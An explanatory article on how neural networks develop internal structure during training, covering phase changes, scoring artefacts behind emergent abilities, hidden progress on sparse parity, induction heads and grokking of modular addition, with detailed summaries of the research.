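# How Neural Networks Form Internal Structure in Training: Phase Changes, Grokking and Developmental Interpretability

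## What training designs, what it leaves undesigned, and what "phase change" means

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by repeated small corrections on examples. The people who build a network choose its architecture (how the weights combine with the input), the data, the objective, and the optimiser, which is the rule for changing the weights. They do not choose the procedure that the finished weights carry out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to identify such procedures in networks, makes the same point.

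For example, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained small networks to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 plus 20 gives 7. They examined the trained weights and found that the networks turned each number into an angle and added by rotating around a circle. Nobody had programmed that method, and any other method that gave the same answers would have scored as well.

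A small research field studies how such methods form in the weights, and whether they arrive suddenly or gradually. Its two best-studied cases are induction heads and grokking. Induction heads are components of language models that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict what followed it. In grokking, a network starts to handle unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples. One branch of the field, developmental interpretability, treats the whole of training as a series of structural stages. This work matters in practice because, as Barez and colleagues point out, tests on a half-trained model give limited assurance about the finished one if an ability can appear after only a little more training.

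### How training works

For each example, the network makes a prediction, and a formula converts the difference between that prediction and the correct answer into one number, the loss. Language models predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and their loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01.

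The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how much the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step the other way, using a batch of examples at a time, and then repeats. In a slightly simplified version of the form that Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, use, one step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta_t)$$

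where θ stands for all the weights, L for the average loss on the batch, and η for the step size, or learning rate. The number λ sets the weight decay, a steady pull of all weights towards zero. With λ at 0.001, a weight on which the data exert no push loses half its size in about 700 steps. Large weights survive only where the loss keeps pushing them back up.

Low loss on the training examples is weak evidence that a network has learned anything general, because a network with enough weights can memorise them. Researchers therefore hold some examples back as test data. Nanda and colleagues, for example, trained a network to add pairs of numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. They and other researchers also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Most claims about when a structure formed are based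 on these checkpoints.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each position in the text as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and each successive layer adds its output to that vector. Attention heads move information between positions. A head scores every earlier position for its relevance to the current one, converts the scores into proportions that sum to one, and uses those proportions to mix information from the earlier positions and add it to the current vector. Feed-forward blocks, called MLPs, then process each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. The heads in a layer start out interchangeable, and the code doesn't assign any of them a function. Training determines both which positions a head draws information from and what information it copies.

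A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablation, which means removing or overwriting a component and seeing what the network can no longer do. Barez and colleagues observe that ablating part of a finished model shows only that the behaviour needs that part at that checkpoint. To show that the circuit's formation caused the ability to appear, researchers have to intervene in training itself.

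"Self-organisation" partly describes how this structure forms. The term comes from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. Gershenson and Heylighen's *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?* reports that it has no generally accepted meaning, but that a common core is an increase of order that no outside agent imposes. For artificial systems, the paper adds that the purpose "should not be explicitly designed". Training fits only in part, because nobody places the circuits in a network but somebody writes the loss. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, who brought the term into sustained use in 1947, had a stricter definition. By "organisation" he meant the rule that takes a system from one state to the next. As Cosma Shalizi's notebook *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972* summarises his argument, a system does not organise itself if an outside input changes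 that rule. In training, the rule is the update formula above, which engineers supply. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Self-Organizing System*, Ashby and Heinz von Foerster came to apply the word to an organism and its environment together. In that sense, it suits the network, the data and the loss as one system but is misleading for the network alone.

### Three meanings of "phase change"

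People who study training use "phase change" and "phase transition" for at least three different things. Often they mean a jump in a score, where accuracy or loss stays flat during training and then changes quickly. Sometimes they mean that a circuit formed within a short stretch of training, which is a claim about the weights and needs evidence from them.

Physicists mean something stricter. A physical system at a given temperature has a free energy, a quantity that comes from summing over every arrangement its parts can take. A phase transition is a point where the free energy is singular, for instance where its graph has a corner. Leo Kadanoff's *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (2009) stresses an odd consequence: no finite system can have one. His *Relating Theories via Renormalization* (2011) gives the reason, which is that a finite system's free energy comes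 from a finite collection of smooth functions and so is smooth itself. Two competing phases show how the corner arises. Let N be the number of particles, and let f₁ and f₂ be the free energies per particle of the two phases, in units of the temperature. Then the free energy per particle of the whole is

$$\frac{F}{N} = -\frac{1}{N}\log\left(e^{-N f_1} + e^{-N f_2}\right)$$

For any finite N this is a smooth curve. As N grows, it approaches the smaller of f₁ and f₂, which has a corner where the two cross, and the width of the rounded part shrinks in proportion to 1/N. A kettle holds about 10²⁵ molecules, so the rounding is too small to notice. To make the same claim about a neural network, we have to specify what corresponds to the energy and which number goes to infinity. Singular learning theory, a statistical theory of models in which many weight settings give the same behaviour, provides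 both, and the number that goes to infinity is the number of training examples.

None of these meanings implies another, and writers switch between them. When Timaeus, a research organisation devoted to developmental interpretability, announced its launch, one commenter complained about this. The commenter granted that S-shaped loss curves clearly exist outside toy models, but objected that people who write "phase transition" have often seen only such a curve, while readers may infer a claim about mechanism that needs further evidence. The commenter knew of no realistic network with a clear phase transition in the physicist's sense, and doubted that the formation of induction-like heads had anything to do with the minima of an energy.

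The complaint is fair. A model may pick up many separate skills abruptly while its average loss falls smoothly, because the skills arrive at different times. Many components may also change gradually and add up to a sharp turn in the total. Barez and colleagues use "phase transition" broadly and state that they don't assume the change is discontinuous or that behaviour and internals change together. That is honest, but anyone who claims a phase transition still has to say what changed.

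### Jumps that come from the score

Even a real jump in a score may come from how the score is calculated rather than from a sudden change in the network. Suppose a network must produce an answer of several tokens and gets credit only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is the per-token accuracy raised to the power of the number of tokens.

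| Chance of getting one token right | Expected errors in ten tokens | Chance of ten out of ten | Chance of fifty out of fifty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.11 | 0.00001 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

As per-token accuracy rises gradually from 0.80 to 0.99, the model goes from mostly failing to mostly succeeding on answers that require ten correct tokens. When an answer requires fifty, the score stays near zero for most of that rise and then increases sharply, even though nothing abrupt has happened in the network.

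*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) used this arithmetic to challenge a popular claim. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) had called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Schaeffer and colleagues assume that per-token loss falls smoothly as a power of model size. The probability of a correct token is then e^(−loss), and the probability of a perfect answer is that probability raised to the number of tokens in the answer. They concede that real token errors are not independent and use the formula as an approximation.

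GPT-3 models seemed to acquire two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition abruptly as they got bigger. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the same outputs by counting wrong tokens, the improvement was smooth. Part of the apparent suddenness came from small test sets, because a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a perfect answer will usually score exactly zero on a hundred questions. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the jumps that an earlier annotator had marked appeared under two all-or-nothing scores, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. The group also deliberately produced jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by counting a reconstructed image as a success only when its error fell below a cutoff.

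This seems decisive against inferring an abrupt internal change from an all-or-nothing score, but it shows less than the word "mirage" suggests. The experiments compare models of different sizes, not one model at different moments of training, so they aren't evidence about training time, though the same arithmetic applies there. Schaeffer and colleagues also say they do not claim that real jumps are impossible. And for some purposes, the threshold is what people care about. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reported Jason Wei's reply that in arithmetic, the right answer is all that matters.

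Some jumps remain when the score is changed. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues scored intermediate checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams by the probability given to the correct choice and by the squared error of the predicted probabilities. Both continuous measures began to improve at the same point as accuracy, once the training loss had dropped below a certain level. This is a threshold in loss rather than in training time, but it appeared with all three scores. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), lists modular arithmetic and some translation tasks as cases where the metric explanation does not work well. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) follows single training runs, finds that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary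 use, shift together, and concludes that the model reorganises. The joint shift makes a scoring artefact unlikely, but statistics about the words a model produces cannot identify a circuit.

The argument about scores assumes that the per-token loss falls smoothly, so it doesn't apply when the loss itself drops abruptly. How fast a circuit formed is a separate question, which we can answer only by examining the weights.

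### Hidden progress

Barak and colleagues studied sparse parity, a task on which the loss does drop abruptly. The input is a string of n bits, each +1 or −1. The label is the product of k of them, and the network has to discover which k. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 candidate sets. The task is hard because the product of any wrong set of bits has zero correlation with the label, even if all but one of the bits are right. On almost every architecture they tried, loss and error stayed at chance level for a long time and then fell quickly.

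Experiments contradict the idea that training wanders at random until it finds the answer. A random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but in a million trials no run succeeded near the start. The time to success depended heavily on the initial weights and rather little on which examples came later. If training were random search, a very wide network should also act like many searches run in parallel, but very wide networks did not gain the speedup this would predict.

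Instead, training slowly amplifies a small initial difference between the relevant and irrelevant weights. The source of this difference can be seen in a single simple neuron with equal starting weights. The gradient for each weight depends on the label multiplied by that weight's input bit. If the bit belongs to the hidden set, it cancels out of the label (a ±1 squared is 1), leaving a product of k−1 bits. Otherwise, the result is a product of k+1 bits. At the start, the neuron is active when the majority of the bits are +1, and for even k a majority vote correlates more strongly with the shorter product. The gradient therefore distinguishes the relevant weights from the first step, but by a margin far too small to show in the predictions.

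Barak and colleagues also analysed an idealised network in which the input splits into k blocks, each with one relevant bit. The weights on the relevant bits grow at a rate equal to their own (k−1)th power, while the expected change in all the other weights is zero. For k = 3 and a starting value of 1, each relevant weight at time t is w = 1/(1−t). If each block has 10,000 bits, the irrelevant ones add noise of size about 100. At t = 0.9 the weight has grown tenfold, but the error rate is still 49.97%, almost the same as random guessing. At t = 0.99 the weight is 100 and the error rate is about 34%. At t = 0.999 there are almost no errors. The error rate barely changes for the first nine-tenths of the run, even though one smooth equation governs the weight's growth throughout.

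This led to the idea of a progress measure, which Barak and colleagues define as a number computed from the state of training, such as the weights, that predicts how long success will take. Their example is the largest distance that any single weight has moved from its starting value. This distance climbs steadily through the plateau and behaves differently when the network trains on pure noise. Nanda and colleagues add that a progress measure should vary more smoothly than the abrupt change, come before it, and have a causal link to it.

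Sparse parity is an artificial puzzle, and Barak and colleagues leave open how much of language or programming contains puzzles like it. The plateau also depends on the network, not just the task. Two of their networks, with a polynomial in place of the usual activation function and a hundred or more hidden units, showed no plateau, and their error fell steadily from the start. The distance a weight has moved is also of limited practical use, because it shows that something is building up but doesn't identify it. Researchers usually get more informative measures by taking apart the finished mechanism and then scoring earlier checkpoints, as Barez and colleagues note, so these measures become available only after the change they would have predicted.

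## Induction heads and the early phase change in language models

Researchers know how a finished induction head works, so they can look for its parts in earlier checkpoints. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines the head by its behaviour on a string of random tokens that appears twice in a row. While the model processes the second appearance, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token in the first (prefix matching) and raises the probability of the token it attends to (copying). Because the tokens are random, knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. Real heads meet the definition to varying degrees, so researchers give each one a prefix-matching score, the average share of its attention that falls on the correct position.

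### A circuit of two heads

If each word in the text "Mrs Dursley smiled. Mrs" is one token, an induction head makes "Dursley" the likely next word. To do this, it depends on a head in an earlier layer.

That earlier head is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the position just before and adds information about the token there to the current position's vector. The vector at "Dursley" then encodes both the current token, "Dursley", and the previous one, "Mrs".

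The induction head is in a later layer. Like every attention head, it computes a query vector from the current position and a key vector from each position it can attend to, then attends to the positions whose keys match the query. At the final "Mrs", its query matches any key that indicates the previous token was "Mrs". Only the key at "Dursley" does, so the head attends there and copies the token's identity to the final position, which raises the probability of "Dursley". The circuit stores nothing about the Dursleys and works for any pair of tokens.

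A one-layer model of ordinary size can't do this. In the first layer, the vector at "Dursley" contains only that word and perhaps its position, so no key can show that "Mrs" came before it. Two layers are enough. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes induction heads in a two-layer model with one head per layer and no MLPs. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different circuit, in which the earlier head finds the previous "Mrs" and passes on its position, and the later head attends to the position after it. The possibility of different circuits is a good reason to define an induction head by its behaviour.

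### What changes early in training

In-context learning here means that a model predicts tokens late in a text better than early ones by using the text itself, without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. They followed 34 transformers through training, from one-layer models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, and ran more than 50,000 ablations of single attention heads.

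In models with more than one layer, in-context learning stayed below 0.15 nats (the unit of a loss based on natural logarithms) until about 2.5 billion training tokens. It reached roughly 0.4 nats by about 5 billion tokens and stayed there. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Prefix-matching scores rose sharply in the same window, and the overall loss curve showed a small bump, a stretch of faster improvement. One-layer models showed no bump, formed no induction heads and gained little in-context learning.

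"Phase change" here covers both a jump in a score and the formation of a circuit. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain a jump in the loss, and other choices of token position gave the same result. Individual predictions also changed as the circuit would lead us to expect. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the model got much better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", a phrase that recurs. It got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

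Still, two things that happen together may have a common cause. Models might learn at this point to combine layers in general, which would allow induction heads and much else. The evidence from large models is also coarse, since they had only about 15 checkpoints each. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key of a position with the key of the position before it:

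$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets α separately for each head, and σ turns it into a proportion between 0 and 1. The key at "Dursley" can now include information about "Mrs" without help from an earlier layer. If induction heads cause the jump, one-layer models should now show it, and they do. In two-layer models, the jump comes earlier than before. This is much stronger evidence than the timing alone, although smeared keys would also help any other mechanism that uses pairs of neighbouring tokens.

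The ablations provide even stronger evidence. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Removing most other heads raised the in-context learning score. Olsson and colleagues suggest that this is because removing them worsens ordinary prediction, which leaves more errors for copying to correct. The score can therefore rise when a model gets worse.

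"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates its evidence that induction heads supply most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models. For small models with MLPs, it rates the evidence as causal but of medium strength, because attention and MLPs may produce in-context learning jointly. For large models, it rates the evidence as correlational, because it includes no ablations of them.

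### Do induction heads drive in-context learning?

The larger hypothesis is that induction heads supply most in-context learning in models of every size. Literal copying couldn't account for that much, so some heads would also have to match text that is similar but not identical. Olsson and colleagues found such heads in their 13-billion-parameter model. One that passed the random-token test also helped with translation, by attending to the earlier-language equivalent of the next word needed. Another put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right category in an invented sorting task. These hand-picked cases show what such heads can do, but not how much in-context learning they account for.

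The score is also a problem for the larger claim. After the phase change, it is about 0.4 nats for both a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model. Large models predict better throughout, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, which the score ignores. Most people also use "in-context learning" to mean something different, few-shot learning, in which a model sees a few worked examples in its prompt and then does the task.

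In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested few-shot learning directly and got a different answer. In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, they compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output carries a compact representation of the task. To find the function-vector heads, they shuffled the labels on the examples in the prompt so that it no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct prompts and measured how much more likely the model became to give the right answer.

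Induction heads and function-vector heads were mostly distinct. In seven models, the top 2% of each kind did not overlap. But a head that scored high on one measure tended to score fairly high on the other, so an ablation of induction heads that ignores this correlation also removes some function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, at least in models above a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

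On the loss-based measure, by contrast, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank with size. Much of the dispute therefore comes from using one name for two abilities. That doesn't explain all of it, because in the smallest models neither kind of head affected the loss-based measure more than random heads did, which fits poorly with the earlier ablations.

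In the Pythia models, which have many published checkpoints, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise with the induction heads, long before the appearance of the function-vector heads that supposedly drive it. Many function-vector heads had also been strong induction heads earlier in training, but no head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction heads help the model develop function-vector heads. Ablating heads in the finished model can't test this, because one mechanism can be necessary for another to form but unnecessary afterwards.

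No later study settles the question, but two narrow it. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary models with "grown" models, which start shallow and gain depth by duplicating layers, and "looped" models, which apply the same layers repeatedly. Removing heads with high induction scores hurt few-shot performance more in grown and looped models than in ordinary ones, while function-vector heads stayed important. The relative importance of the two kinds of head thus depends partly on how a model gets its depth.

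Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, intervened in training. They estimated how much each training example strengthened an induction head, then retrained Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters with the most influential examples removed or duplicated. Removing these examples delayed the heads' formation and duplicating them sped it up, while the same changes to random examples had little effect. In-context learning, measured by loss, changed along with the heads. Chen and colleagues call this direct causal evidence, which is a little too strong because the influential examples were highly repetitive text, such as XML and LaTeX, that could also teach other ways of using context. They concede that hidden common causes remain possible. Because they measured loss, their result supports the original claim about late tokens but doesn't show whether the heads contribute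 to few-shot learning.

### Why the heads form abruptly

A popular explanation is that the two heads are useful only together. The induction head needs previous-token information to find a match, and nothing else uses that information, so neither head receives much gradient until the other exists.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, tested a more detailed version. They trained two-layer attention-only transformers on short sequences of two labelled images followed by an unlabelled image from one of the same two classes. The labels were random in every sequence, so the network had to find the matching image and copy its label. Accuracy stayed at 50% for a while, because the network had learned only to choose between the two labels present, and then rose quickly to 99.99%.

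Singh and colleagues fixed chosen activations throughout training and watched how the rest of the circuit developed, to find out what slowed the network's learning. They identified three subcircuits that each develop smoothly but whose interaction may produce the sudden drop in loss. One copies the label to the output, a step that earlier researchers had often assumed was easy.

A simplified case shows how a circuit's output can rise abruptly even though its parts change smoothly. Suppose the circuit's useful output is the product of three strengths. The gradient on each strength is then proportional to the product of the other two. If the three are equal, they follow the equation that Barak and colleagues derived for sparse parity with three relevant bits. The final acceleration is real, but it follows a long period of measurable growth.

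In the same experiments, several induction heads formed. Removing any one of them barely affected accuracy, except that removing the strongest lowered it by about 1%. Yet the strongest head alone reached 98% accuracy, and the others together could replace it. A small effect from removing a single head, a common ablation test, is therefore poor evidence that the head does nothing.

Chen and colleagues found no sign that the abrupt change happens because the model meets a crucial batch of training examples. Influential examples came evenly from the whole stretch of training they examined. Those taken from before or after the critical steps also worked better than random ones when inserted at those steps. The heads' scores kept rising even when the researchers randomly masked 95% of the samples in the window, so that those samples had no effect on the weights. Pythia models train on about two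 million tokens per step, so the remaining 5% still contained about 100,000 tokens, with plenty of repeated phrases. Chen and colleagues conclude that the circuit builds up steadily and that repetitive examples only speed it up.

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, reach a sharper conclusion for one part of the circuit, the copying of the previous token. They study a single attention layer that must output the preceding token at each position, and work out which attention pattern is most probable given the training data. The problem reduces to how much attention spreads evenly over the text and how much falls on the previous token. The most probable pattern is the one that minimises an energy-like function of these two quantities.

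With softmax attention, the usual kind that turns scores into proportions, this function has two valleys, one for near-even attention and one for copying. The near-even valley is deeper when data are scarce. In their example, the copying valley becomes deeper at about 300 training sequences, and the favoured pattern jumps from near-even attention to copying, which is a phase transition in the physicist's sense. With linear attention, which leaves out the softmax step, copying grows gradually after an earlier transition to even attention. Trained networks followed both predictions closely.

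Lavie and colleagues infer that softmax copying arrives without any precursor signal. However, the jump appears as the amount of training data increases across separately trained networks. Within one run, gradient descent moves the weights in small steps, and the theory does not rule out hidden progress of the kind Singh and colleagues saw. The theory also leaves out the induction head itself, and it is an open question whether adding that second layer changes the type of transition.

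### Predicting when they form

Even an abrupt change may come at a predictable time. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small GPT-2-style models with many combinations of batch size B (texts per update) and context size C (tokens per text). They took the start of the rise in the best head's prefix-matching score as the moment of emergence. The number of updates needed was close to

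$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

Model size made no significant difference to when the heads formed, and predicted and observed token counts correlated at 0.986 across models of 50 million to 7 billion parameters. With 1,024-token texts in batches of 16, the formula predicts that the heads form after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With batches of 512, it predicts about 780 updates, or 410 million tokens. Because larger batches mean the heads form after fewer updates but more tokens, the number of tokens at which they form means little without the batch size.

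The formula is best read as a rule for training set-ups similar to those it is based on. The small models of Olsson and colleagues were trained on about a million tokens per update, in texts of 8,192 tokens. For these settings, the formula predicts that the phase change starts at roughly 0.4 billion tokens, but it started several times later. Texts of that length are outside the range the formula is based on, and those models' learning rate also rose slowly over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which the formula doesn't account for.

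Whether induction heads form at all depends on repetition in the data. Aoyama and colleagues varied how often a token that had already appeared in a text came up again, and how reliably the same token followed it. Reliability mattered more. Induction heads formed when 10% of tokens were such repeats and the old continuation followed 90% of the time. They did not form when 90% were repeats and the old continuation followed 10% of the time, although both data sets had the same number of repeated pairs. In natural text, more repetition made the rise steeper without clearly changing when it began, so how abruptly the same circuit forms depends partly on the data.

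Induction heads are harder to date in published models. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) first found at least three strong induction heads at about 6 billion tokens in Pythia 1B, 23 billion in OLMo 1B and 20 billion in OLMoE, which uses only about one billion of its seven billion parameters for each token. Most of that spread could come from the timing of the checkpoints, since OLMoE's earliest is at 20 billion tokens and the main Pythia series jumps from 1 to 6 billion. Xu separately found a strong head in Pythia at step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens. That fits the formula, which puts the start of the rise at about 0.8 billion tokens for Pythia's batches, though Aoyama and colleagues had Pythia models in their own comparison.

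Xu also looked for an early sign by measuring how many dimensions a head's output effectively occupies across many examples. In Pythia's strongest induction head, this number had risen from about 3 to 27 by 0.5 billion tokens, when the head still showed no induction behaviour. But it has drawbacks as a warning signal. It fell by half before rising again, it also rises in heads that develop other functions, and Xu needed the finished model to know which head to examine. In previous-token heads, the signal and the behaviour appeared at the same checkpoint, so there was no advance warning. This agrees with the theory of Lavie and colleagues, but ten checkpoints per model are too few to confirm it.

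Predicting which heads will form the circuit is a separate problem from predicting when it will form. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, a theoretical study of attention-only transformers, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) found that the random starting weights determine which of several possible circuits forms, with sharp boundaries between the outcomes. In real models, the heads that first form the circuit may not remain part of it. In each of Xu's three models, of all the heads that were in the circuit either when it formed or at the end of training, only about a third were in it at both times. OLMoE's two strongest early induction heads had almost entirely lost the behaviour by the end, while other heads had taken it up. The ability appears early and stays, but the heads that carry it out keep changing long after the bump in the loss.

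## Grokking and the circuit for modular addition

Induction heads form early in training, while the loss is still falling, but grokking happens long after the training loss has nearly stopped falling. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first described it in small transformers trained to fill in the missing entries of arithmetic tables. In the best-known run, on division modulo 97, the network trained on half the table. It saw each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. It got nearly all its training entries right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, accuracy barely rose above chance before 100,000 steps and became nearly perfect only after almost a million.

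Many networks improve slightly on unseen examples after they have fitted the training examples. In grokking, the improvement starts from chance and can end at perfect accuracy. Grokking differs from double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as the model grows or training continues, but the two can overlap. In the division run, the test loss rose between about 100 and 100,000 steps before it fell again. The run is a case of grokking because the network generalised long after it had fitted the training examples.

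The size of that gap depends on the amount of data. With plenty of examples, training and test accuracy rise together. Power and colleagues also studied a table of permutations of five objects. When the network trained on 25 to 30% of that table, removing 1% of the training data raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. On some tables, the network did not generalise at all. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it only memorised the training examples, even with 95% of the entries.

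### Addition as rotation

The network that Nanda and colleagues took apart adds numbers modulo 113 much as a clock adds hours. It turns each number a into the angle 2πka/113, where the frequency k is the number of times the angle goes round the circle as a runs through all 113 values. The embedding, a table with one vector for each input symbol, supplies the sine and cosine of the angle. The attention heads and the MLP then combine the two numbers by means of the school identities

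$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y, \qquad \sin(x+y) = \sin x\cos y + \cos x\sin y$$

Finally, the output weights give every candidate answer c the score cos(2πk(a+b−c)/113). This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because a+b−c is then a multiple of 113. The network adds up these scores for several frequencies k.

For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2. At frequency 1, each unit is 51.4 degrees, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. These angles add up to 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the position of 2. The candidate answers score as follows.

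| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 and 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 and 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answers score 0.62. Each frequency gives high scores to different wrong answers, so when the scores are added, the right answer's total is much higher than any other. The extra frequencies matter more with 113 numbers, because any single frequency then gives some wrong answer a score of 0.998. Nanda and colleagues' main network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights on all five, the right answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score above about 2.6.

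The ablations are better evidence that the network computes this way than the wave patterns in its weights, which would not prove it by themselves. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest was noise. Deleting the ten directions in the MLP's activity that carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among 113 answers. The description fits 433 of the 512 MLP neurons well and the rest less well.

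### What built up before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could measure how much of the circuit was present at earlier checkpoints. They used two progress measures, restricted loss and excluded loss. For restricted loss, they kept only the five frequencies in the output to measure how well the circuit would do by itself. For excluded loss, they removed those five and scored what remained on the training examples to measure how well the network could do without the circuit.

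The two measures divide training into three phases. An epoch is one pass through the training examples, and here each epoch was a single update.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

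During circuit formation, the network came to rely on the circuit even for examples it had memorised. Its answers on unseen pairs stayed wrong because the memorising weights still contributed to the output. Test loss fell only after weight decay had removed most of those weights.

Test accuracy can jump even when the circuit strengthens smoothly. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* that a prediction becomes correct when the right answer's score exceeds that of every wrong answer. If most unseen pairs cross this threshold at a similar circuit strength, accuracy rises steeply.

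In this network, the test score improved suddenly, but the circuit took 8,000 epochs to form. Some changes in the weights were more sudden. Their total size fell much faster during cleanup than before it, and the embedding became concentrated on a few frequencies mostly in that phase.

Neither measure predicted when the jump would happen, since calculating either one requires the five frequencies of the finished network. Nanda and colleagues also say they have no general criterion for when a transition will happen.

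Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, used a more practical signal that requires no knowledge of the circuit. At intervals during training, they fitted a new output layer to the network's internal features, using only the training pairs, and tested it on unseen ones. In 20 runs on addition modulo 31, the training loss varied by less than 8% over a stretch of training fixed in advance, while the network's accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90%. The new output layer reached 90% accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network did, so the useful features existed well before the network's own output layer could use them. These runs used an unusual training rule whose steps stay the same length however small the gradient becomes, so the gap may differ under ordinary training.

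### Is weight decay the cause?

The standard explanation of grokking is that weight decay penalises memorisation. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) give the most precise version in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, where they call a circuit efficient if it produces large output scores from small weights. After a network has fitted its training examples, raising its scores still lowers the loss by making it more confident, but this requires larger weights, which weight decay penalises. If a memorising circuit and a general circuit both fit the data, training gradually strengthens the more efficient one and weakens the other. Grokking follows if the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn.

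This account also explains why the amount of data matters. Each new example adds to what a memorising circuit must store, while a general circuit already handles it. Memorising is therefore more efficient than generalising for very small datasets and less efficient for large ones, with a critical size in between. Varma and colleagues derived two predictions from this and confirmed both. When they continued training a grokked network on a dataset well below the critical size, it went back to memorising, which they call ungrokking. Near the critical size, a network improved late but stopped at 83% test accuracy. Ungrokking is strong evidence for the account because they predicted it before anyone had reported it, and because the network loses the general solution without seeing any new examples.

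The run that made grokking famous is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Power and colleagues used no weight decay in it, to show how late generalisation can begin, but Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation, meaning a constraint that discourages complicated solutions. The two set-ups differ in several ways, including the share of the table used for training, which was 50% for Power and colleagues and 30% for Nanda and colleagues.

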